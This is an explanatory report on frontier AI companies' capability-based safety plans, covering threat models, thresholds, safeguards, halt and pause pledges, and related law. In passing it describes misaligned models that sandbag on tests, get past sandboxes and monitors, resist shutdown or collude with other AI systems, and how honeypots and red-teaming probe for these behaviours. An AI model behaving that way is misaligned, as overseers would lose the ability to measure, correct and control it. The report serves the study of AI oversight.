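# Preparing for advanced AI by testing what models can do, and the limits of that approach

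## What is a capability-based preparedness plan?

A capability-based preparedness plan is a published policy in which a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) sets out which abilities would make one of its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and which protections it will have in place before it proceeds with a model that has them. These companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They use different names for similar plans: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each centers on an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do X, the company will do Y before proceeding with it.

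Capability, in this field, means what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do it, which is more than an ordinary user sees. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a computer network may still be able to, and a different prompt or a little more training may get it to do so. Propensity means what a model tends to do of its own accord in a given situation. A test that measures only capability would give the same score to a model that never tries to break into a network unasked and an equally skilled model that tries at the first opportunity.

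A capable model can cause harm through misuse, when a person directs it to do harm, or through misalignment, when it acts against the intentions of its developer or user. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists safeguards against "a malicious user" separately from those against "a misaligned model". A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its conversations, restricting who may use it, or protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

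### Where the plans came from

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023. Companies began to publish plans in September 2023, and in December OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework, labelled a beta. That version covered four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons) and graded each from "low" to "critical". OpenAI planned to grade every model twice, before and after adding protections. It would release a model only if the second grade was "medium" or lower, and would develop a model further only if that grade was "high" or lower. The company called these levels speculative and expected to revise them.

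In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish plans of this kind, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published plans, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none. All twelve plans describe protections for models in use. Only nine are capability-based in the strict sense, because the plans from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA contain no capability thresholds. Only eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

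Publishing a plan was once purely voluntary, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

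### The steps of a plan

Where a plan does contain thresholds, it runs through roughly the same chain.

1. The company chooses a severe harm that it wants to prevent.
2. It writes a threat model, a description of a route by which some capability leads to that harm, naming who acts and how.
3. From the threat model it derives a capability threshold, a described ability that triggers the promised safeguards once a model has it.
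4. It tests the model against the threshold. This includes elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability through tools, prompting or further training.
5. If the model has reached the threshold, or may have, the company applies the safeguards.
6. A named person or body decides whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to proceed.
7. The company publishes a summary of what it found and did.

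The company completes the first three steps largely on paper, often before the model exists. Errors in these steps carry through to the later ones. If nobody lists a particular route to harm, the company sets no threshold for it and so doesn't test for it.

### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is an example of this chain. The wording below comes from the second version of the framework, published in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document. The model in this example is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. It could research a question across many websites, operate a web browser and run code.

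OpenAI's plan starts by defining severe harm. An outcome counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high and handles lesser harms by other means. It tracks a capability closely only if the capability could plausibly cause severe harm, the company can measure it, the harm was not possible with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons meet these conditions. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but removed it from the framework in 2025 because, in the company's view, it does not fit the definition of severe harm.

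The threat model concerns terrorism. If a model can guide people who lack expertise, attacks by non-state groups or individuals become more likely and more frequent, even if the weapons are not new. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with ChatGPT agent, describes how OpenAI developed this threat model in more detail with outside specialists. They settled on two routes, in which the model helps either novices or experts towards a known threat. Only the novice route corresponds to the "High" threshold, but OpenAI prepared safeguards for both. The analysis also indicated that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model over weeks or months, which gives a defender time to notice the person and close the account.

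A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject, so the definition leaves out both complete laymen and trained specialists. The word "known" excludes inventing new threats, which falls under the higher "Critical" level. The help must be counterfactual, meaning more than the person could have got from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This is a measure of uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Because the comparison is fixed at 2021, assistance still counts even if every chatbot on the market comes to offer it.

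OpenAI then tested a version of ChatGPT agent that it had trained not to refuse. The results were mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the model did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median score of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, it scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of experts with doctorates, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus. The earlier models had also passed the 63% threshold. On ten hard questions that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio chose because they depend on searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. Seven invited experts, who each spent three to five hours with the model, thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields a good deal.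 They judged that an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" as a precaution, although it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements can take a model past a threshold even if no single one looks important. This seems a sensible way to decide, but it relies on judgement rather than direct measurement. None of the biology tests that OpenAI listed compared novices working with the model against novices working without it, which is the comparison needed to apply the threshold as worded.

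The decision brought the safeguards into force. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on biology that could be used for good or harm. It also ran two automated monitors on all of the product's traffic. A fast one picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a slower one, which judged whether the user could safely see the answer. Staff and automated systems also looked for suspicious accounts, banned users and could, in extreme cases, notify the police. No single layer was close to perfect. When specialists with relevant doctorates tried to extract forbidden material, the training alone produced a safe answer about 88% of the time. The slower monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content in a set chosen to be difficult. These figures come from different sets of hard cases, so multiplying the two failure rates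 would not reliably give the chance that something gets past both.

At OpenAI, the named body is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of people from across the company. It first recommended that OpenAI treat the model as "High" and later found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Its power is limited because, under the framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without them. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on a release. A board committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them.

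As the last step, OpenAI published the system card, which contains the test results, the reasoning behind the precautionary decision and a summary of an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI kept the full report private, partly because some details could help an attacker. Outsiders can therefore follow the argument without being able to check all of the evidence for it.

### Two separate questions

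Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk. AI Lab Watch's commentary *ChatGPT Agent* noted that this was also the first time OpenAI's claim that a system was safe depended on its safeguards. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written that its confidence in the areas it tracked had so far come from the limitations of its models. This is an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. While that argument holds, a capability test can provide most of the evidence for safety. Once a model may have crossed a threshold, the test shows only that the company needs another basis for claiming the model is safe.

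Two questions need separate answers: what can the model do, and does anyone know how to make it safe once it can do it? The biology tests on ChatGPT agent help answer the first. The refusals and monitors were a fairly narrow attempt to make the model safe, because they left the ability in the model and made it harder for a user to reach.

Protecting against a misaligned model is harder, because the model itself may be working around the protections. OpenAI lists several claims a company might try to establish in that case, such as that the model reliably applies human values in new situations, or that overseers would detect and stop a harmful action. It adds that many of the safeguard techniques it lists need further research. For the "Critical" level, the 2025 framework describes the abilities that would count but specifies no safeguards. OpenAI instead promises to halt development until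 it has specified some.

That gap has since come to matter in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described an approach that combines alignment (the effort to make a model act as people intend) with sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model), blocking and monitoring. Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult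 to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

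## Why begin with what a model can do?

Starting with capability is attractive mainly because, if a company can show that its model cannot cause severe harm, it does not need to trust the model, its users or its own monitors. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call inability "the simplest and best understood argument" for expecting a system not to behave in a certain way. They add that developers at the time largely relied on it, sometimes without saying so.

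### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give the usual form of an inability argument inside one. In plainer words, it runs like this:

1. Specialists have worked out how people, or the model itself, could cause the severe harm if nothing restrained the model.
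2. They have designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the real thing, and a model that fails these tasks could not carry out any of the routes they found.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after further training aimed at them.
4. That kind of training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, including after updates.
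6. The specialists are about as good at finding routes to harm as the attackers and the model are.

Conclusion: the model cannot cause the severe harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.

The claim that the model fails the tasks is the only test result, and the other claims are judgements about the test, the people who designed it or the future. Clymer and colleagues think the claim about the specialists' skill could be difficult to justify. Attackers can add software that makes a model more effective, and a test team is unlikely to find the best version of that software. So the team has to argue that attackers won't do much better than it did, or that it will notice in time if they do.

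Goemans and colleagues apply the argument to cyberattacks, beginning with the easiest routes to harm. In one of these, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are hacking exercises, known as capture-the-flag challenges, which test whether the model lets that person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. If a model cannot help with the easy attacks, it probably cannot help with the harder ones either. But this reasoning covers only attacks that resemble known ones. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release and revising the argument if any appear.

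### Risk as a product

The contribution of a capability test is easier to see if the risk of severe harm is a product of three chances:

chance of severe harm = C × A × F

C is the chance that the model is capable of the harm. A is the chance that someone, or the model itself, attempts it, given that the model is capable. F is the chance that the safeguards then fail to stop the attempt. The numbers in this table are invented and are not estimates for any real model.

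| Case | C | A | F | Chance of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no safeguards | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Capable model, no safeguards | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 47.5% |
| Capable model, safeguards that work 80% of the time | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.5% |
| Capable model, safeguards that work 99% of the time | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.01 | about 0.5% |

The weak model carries a small risk even without safeguards, which illustrates the inability argument. To make the capable model equally safe, the company needs safeguards that work about 99 times in 100. More capability testing would hardly help the company. If testers became certain that the model was capable, the risk in the third row would rise from 9.5% to 10%, whereas halving F would halve the risk.

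A company also has little influence over how many people want to build a weapon. If the danger is misalignment, A is the model's own propensity, which training may lower. But such training is also a safeguard, and the company would have to show that it works. So once C is close to one, the case for safety depends entirely on safeguards.

The table probably makes the capable model look safer than it is. It keeps F the same however able the model is, yet a model that is good at breaking into networks may also be good at getting past its monitors. *Safety Cases* predicted that developers would rely less on arguments from inability as models improved. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) made the same prediction and warned that the other kinds of argument lacked well-established methods, although the stakes would be higher by the time anyone needed them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*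 (2025) points out that one of those other kinds, a case built on containing a model, also assumes that the model's abilities stay below some level.

### Two premises behind the tests

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify two premises that many safety cases rely on. The first is that if a model does not show an ability in tests, it probably cannot use that ability to cause harm. The second is that testers will see weaker precursor abilities before a model acquires a dangerous one.

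Failing a test is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into networks of that kind, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt, tools or training. Testers have often got much better results from the same model by improving the software around it. A test therefore gives a lower bound on ability, while the inability argument depends on an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell when testers have drawn out everything a model can do.

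How far tests can be trusted to find dangerous abilities depends on who would do the harm. For misuse, the testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could. Against amateurs that is realistic, since a company can test a version that does not refuse and can train it specifically on dangerous tasks. The advantage mostly disappears if someone steals the weights, and it may not exist against a government with its own specialists. Tests are much less reliable for a misaligned model acting on its own, because it might use an ability that no tester has found or deliberately do badly in the test (sandbagging).

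The premise about warning signs matters because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Developers test the current model and, if they see no precursor, treat some further growth as safe. This works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is wider than the gap between tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the precursor appears when a company has put 10 units of computing into a model and the dangerous ability appears at 30. A company that tests at 8 and 32 units finds neither ability in the first test and both in the second, but an extra test at 16 would have found the precursor before the dangerous ability appeared.

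More frequent tests do not solve the problem if one advance produces both abilities together. A new training method or a better way of eliciting what a model already knows could do this. Companies can leave a margin by adding safeguards when an ability seems near, but they have to guess how wide that margin should be. Discovering an ability late may be tolerable when the risk is misuse, provided the company has not released the model and keeps the weights secure. When the risk is misalignment, the discovery could come too late, because training a powerful model and using it inside the company may already be dangerous.

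Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests should continue but should not be the main way of ensuring safety, though they admit they have no adequate replacement. Their recommendations, which include outside audits and more conservative limits, would improve the tests and the response to them but would not remove these problems.

### Other places to draw the line

Capability thresholds have alternatives, which can be compared using the product above. A capability threshold applies to C. A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, uses a rough stand-in for C. A limit on estimated risk applies to the final result, including how severe the harm would be. A test of propensity measures A in the case where the model itself is the danger.

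Compute is the easiest measure to apply. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and more compute has generally meant more capable models. The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter duties on its provider, if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). But better methods can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and a large model may have only harmless abilities. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A limit on training compute does not count that extra computing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using compute only as a first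 filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

Risk thresholds are the most principled option because they address what people care about, which is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Other industries use them. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a number in advance would also make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its new model carries.

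Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, because frontier AI lacks the long record of well-understood failures that aviation has. A firm limit on risk would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. And someone has to decide how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits, which Koessler and colleagues think regulators can do most legitimately. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold, work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and then base their decisions mainly on those abilities.

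The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between compute and risk. The Forum is an industry body whose members write these frameworks, and its brief draws on the paper by Koessler and colleagues, so its agreement with them is weaker support than it might seem. The compromise still makes sense while risk estimates remain poor, but capability thresholds don't account for the circumstances in which a model is used. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is more dangerous where anyone can order the necessary DNA than where suppliers check their customers.

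The brief also describes outcome-based thresholds, which Meta adopted in 2025. A company using them starts with an outcome it considers intolerable, then assesses whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it. These thresholds account for more of the circumstances, but they depend even more on the company thinking of the right scenarios.

### Capability was meant to be half of the test

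Testing propensity was part of the approach from the start. In May 2023, before any company had published a plan, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) asked for both capability tests and propensity tests, which it called alignment evaluations. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This amounts to setting A to one. Before deploying such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, through alignment evaluations, that the model would behave as intended. Those evaluations would test, for example, whether the model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, resists being shut down or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems.

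Shevlane and colleagues expected propensity tests to be the hardest to build. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. Testers can stage such a chance in a trap called a honeypot. Barnett and Thiergart note that a honeypot can expose a misaligned model but can't show that a well-behaved one is aligned, since the model may have detected the trap. A propensity threshold would therefore be far more useful when a model failed it than when it passed. Capability tests were easier to turn into a rule, which is probably a large part of why the plans came to rely on them.

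### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, defended it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example resembles OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology but adds figures. It covers any model that would give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer promises not to deploy or even keep such a model unless it can reliably withhold the advice from determined users and protect the weights from terrorists.

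Karnofsky's main argument is that people can accept this promise without agreeing about when such a model will arrive. Someone who expects it next year would get important protections then, while someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, would pay for little beyond the tests. They would have to settle that disagreement before agreeing to slow down now or to leave the industry alone. Test designers can also use the promise to decide what to look for, and it gives a company a date to work back from when planning its safeguards. Regulators can later adopt the parts that have worked in practice.

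He acknowledged that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous ability, and that voluntary promises are unlikely to restrain companies racing for large profits. He also thought the method was poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

The argument about timing also requires both sides to be able to recognise when the "if" has come true. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, wrote that he had overestimated how well capability tests would inform the world about the risks. He still credited the approach with making Anthropic build defences it would not otherwise have built. But he described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, nor a convincing one that it is high.

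Anthropic (2026) reported this problem with biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, and the results of longer laboratory studies were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. People who once disagreed about when a model would reach the threshold can then disagree about whether one has. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but found that it was too uncertain to make a strong case for other companies and governments to act.

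## What do the main plans commit companies to, and how firmly?

A company's plan is supposed to determine what the company does once it treats a model as dangerous. How firmly the plan commits the company depends on how the promised response is worded, who judges whether the company has kept its promise, and how easily the company can change the text. The plans of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta share much of their vocabulary but differ on all three points.

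### Four plans compared

OpenAI still appears to be working under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would change the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. No third version seems to have come out by 18 November, when OpenAI next explained how it manages risk.

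Anthropic revises its plan, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), more often. It published version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and OpenAI says its own criteria for choosing which risks to track are partly based on Meta's framework. The table describes these versions.

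| Plan | Areas covered | Thresholds in plain words | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | High: helps a novice make a known weapon, automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or does the work of a good engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: helps an expert create a new kind of threat, breaks into many well-defended critical systems unaided, or fully automates AI research | High: security controls and, for weapons and cyberattacks, safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
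| Anthropic, version 3 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Helps people make known or new weapons; greatly speeds up research; has the access and skill to sabotage important work | Publish regular reports on the risk; delay development only in some competitive situations | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with board oversight |
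| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; models that could undermine human control | Gives enough help to add substantially to expected severe harm; speeds up AI research well beyond its historical pace | Stronger security, and a safety case before release; for AI research, also before large-scale internal use | Internal governance councils |
| Meta, 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | High: helps significantly towards a catastrophic scenario. Critical: uniquely enables one | High: no release until the risk falls. Critical: stop development | Senior executives |

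OpenAI's response to a "High" model varies by area. In biology, the company must protect the weights and guard against misuse before an outside release. In cybersecurity, it must also guard against misalignment before using the model on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitors could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls for a "High" model.

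That last rule is hard to defend, because a model that speeds up AI research would do much of its work inside OpenAI, with access to code and experiments. Its own behaviour matters at least as much as the risk that someone steals it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique of version 2, welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company, which the 2023 version covered in a single sentence. But its author would have preferred self-improvement to trigger the misalignment safeguards too.

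OpenAI also lists "Research Categories", which are abilities it considers worrying but that it cannot yet measure well enough or that do not directly cause severe harm. They include acting for long periods without direction, sandbagging, replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. For each, the plan gives only a "potential response". For instance, if a model can act alone for long periods and is also "High" in a tracked area, OpenAI may require a report on its protections against misalignment. The critique points out that the plan does not make clear when, or even whether, OpenAI will measure these abilities.

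### The halt rule

OpenAI's strongest promise applies to "Critical" models. In all three areas, it promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

Taken literally, the halt in development ends once OpenAI has written down what adequate protection would be. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Together, the rules require OpenAI to stop, define a standard and meet it before continuing. But OpenAI writes the standard and decides whether it has met it. It does not promise to show the standard or that decision to anyone outside the company before work resumes.

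The rule also leaves unclear how much has to stop. "Further development" could mean all training of the model, training of its successors as well, or only work that might make it more capable. Staff could reasonably disagree about whether they may keep using the model to write code during the halt.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no "Critical" models and expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before it had one. When it designated Astra "Critical" on 1 September 2026, version 2 still contained no Critical standard. By then OpenAI had paused some work on the model and continued other work under stricter controls. It described what the safeguards had to achieve in the blog post announcing the designation. The framework does not address whether a blog post can specify a standard, so it is unclear whether this satisfies the halt rule.

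Meta's promise to stop development is simpler, but its threshold is harder to reach because a model might not meet it if another tool already makes the same scenario possible.

### How much protection is enough?

For a "High" model, OpenAI's central promise is again that its safeguards will sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice. The critique disputes that the plan delivers them, arguing that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right goal at any level of danger, so the phrase gives almost no indication of how sure OpenAI has to be. It concludes that the plan "isn't much of a commitment" without a required level of assurance.

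The critique is mostly right about this, though OpenAI's procedure is more specific than the phrase suggests. Staff must identify the plausible ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each one, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. They then write up the results, the remaining risk and any notable limitations in a Safeguards Report. The company sets these standards separately for each deployment, and the framework does not require it to publish them, so an outsider cannot tell in advance whether a monitor that misses one attack in ten would pass.

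The thresholds are also open to interpretation. A model is "High" in biology if its help enables novices to create known threats, but the plan does not say how many. According to the critique, the share could be anywhere from 0.01% to 100%. Among 10,000 people who tried, that would mean anywhere from one success to 10,000. The cybersecurity threshold depends on "automating" attacks, and the same author worries that a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work.

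The people who decide these questions mostly answer to the chief executive, who makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes. Under the framework, its recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. Its members serve for one year, and its chair makes the group's final decisions.

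The framework includes some checks. Any employee may report a suspected violation or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Outside experts may test a model or its safeguards, but only when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised that qualified independent third parties would audit the evaluations. According to the critique, OpenAI ignored that promise, and the new wording is weaker but more honest. Its author expects the company to do whatever its leadership wants and doubts that the advisory group or the board would successfully object. The framework's text cannot prove that prediction, but it contains nothing that would prevent this outcome.

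Changes to the framework go through the same process. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A chief executive could therefore avoid an inconvenient rule by changing it, unless the board intervened.

Since the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's more precise rules have appeared outside the framework. In its August announcement, OpenAI described a monitoring system that alerts safety, security and research staff when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is easier to check than a duty to minimise risk sufficiently, at least for someone with access to the logs. However, the announcement describes current practice, which OpenAI can change without amending the framework.

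### If a rival goes first

A company that holds a model back may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar one with weaker protections. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a section on this possibility. If another developer develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, provided it can rigorously confirm what has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

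1. OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that a determined attacker will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. If one company already gives the help without restriction, a second company's refusals may inconvenience honest users without stopping many attackers.

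How far this is true depends on whether the same attackers can get past both companies' safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's safeguards fail against half of serious attackers and OpenAI's fail against 1%. If the failures are independent, an attacker who tries both models succeeds 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI then loosened its safeguards until they failed 40% of the time, it would still be more protective than its rival, but the attacker's chance of success would rise to 70%. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition about being more protective and still violate the one about overall risk. But if everyone who can defeat OpenAI's safeguards can also defeat the rival's, the attacker's chance is 50% both before and after the change. OpenAI itself assesses which case applies, and it would need good evidence about attackers to know.

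The argument is much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so a second may add little risk. But each model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger, and a rival's runaway model would not make OpenAI's safer. The clause doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of risk, though anyone honestly assessing overall risk would have to.

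The critique nevertheless endorses the clause, because admitting publicly that safeguards have been relaxed is better than relaxing them quietly, and a set procedure could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Its author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thinks the framework is too weak to constrain the company much anyway.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Under the framework, the advisory group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models and their safeguards when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement. The group could therefore accept OpenAI's safeguards because a competitor's are weak, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

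Google DeepMind argues in its plan that one company's protection of its model weights is worth much less to society if the rest of the field does not match it. This is plausible, but it gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped an earlier promise to pause if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

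Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose much of its ability to study the most capable models and influence how others handle them. Anthropic also doubted that a company could meet the old policy's strictest requirements, such as protecting its model weights from the best-equipped governments, without help from a government or the rest of the industry. Its biology tests had also given ambiguous results, which made a pause hard to justify to others.

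The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. Anthropic promises a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and regular Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and its case that it is managing them. The policy provides for outside review of some reports, and an appendix lists commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

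One Roadmap goal was a specific promise with a date and a test. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways around the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 it committed to building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would find at least as many weaknesses as all of those participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. But Anthropic graded the result itself, and the policy lets it modify a goal as long as it records the change.

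Anthropic has used that freedom to change its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automating AI research and developing novel weapons, and changes to how the company governs, reviews and redacts the reports. Listing these changes together helps readers, but they still have to check whether a reassuring conclusion reflects safer models, better safeguards or a different threshold.

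Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The strongest objection to Anthropic's decision is that the pledge to pause applies only when the company has a significant lead, which is when pausing is easiest. It doesn't apply in a close race, when commercial pressure is greatest and an outside observer would most want it. Anthropic also has to judge the size of its own lead, and it has a strong incentive to see its rivals as close behind.

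Anthropic can reply, with some justification, that it would probably have broken the old pledge under enough pressure, and that an honest weaker promise is better than one nobody should rely on. But a public pledge is useful even before it is tested, because employees, customers and journalists can hold the company to it. Now that a duty to publish reports has replaced the pledge, critics have to win an argument about the size of a risk, when before they could simply point out that the company had not stopped.

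The disagreement resembles a standard cooperation problem. Two companies may both prefer pausing together to racing, while each fears being the only one to stop. A company that pledges unconditionally to pause risks stopping alone, but a pledge that lapses whenever a rival is close gives the rival no reason to stop. A promise to pause if the other does, with some way of checking, could suit both, but two separately written policies don't create one. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

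### What the law adds

A law could strengthen these plans by making a company keep its promises, or by setting a standard that every company has to meet whatever it has promised. Most existing rules make companies keep their promises.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it set a safety standard? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding since January 2026 | No; companies must publish and follow their own framework and report serious incidents |
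| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding; companies can choose whether to sign the code | In part; companies must assess and reduce serious risks, but they propose the level they will accept |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No; it is close to California's model |
| Illinois's audit requirement | State law | Not by itself; it adds an outside check |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |

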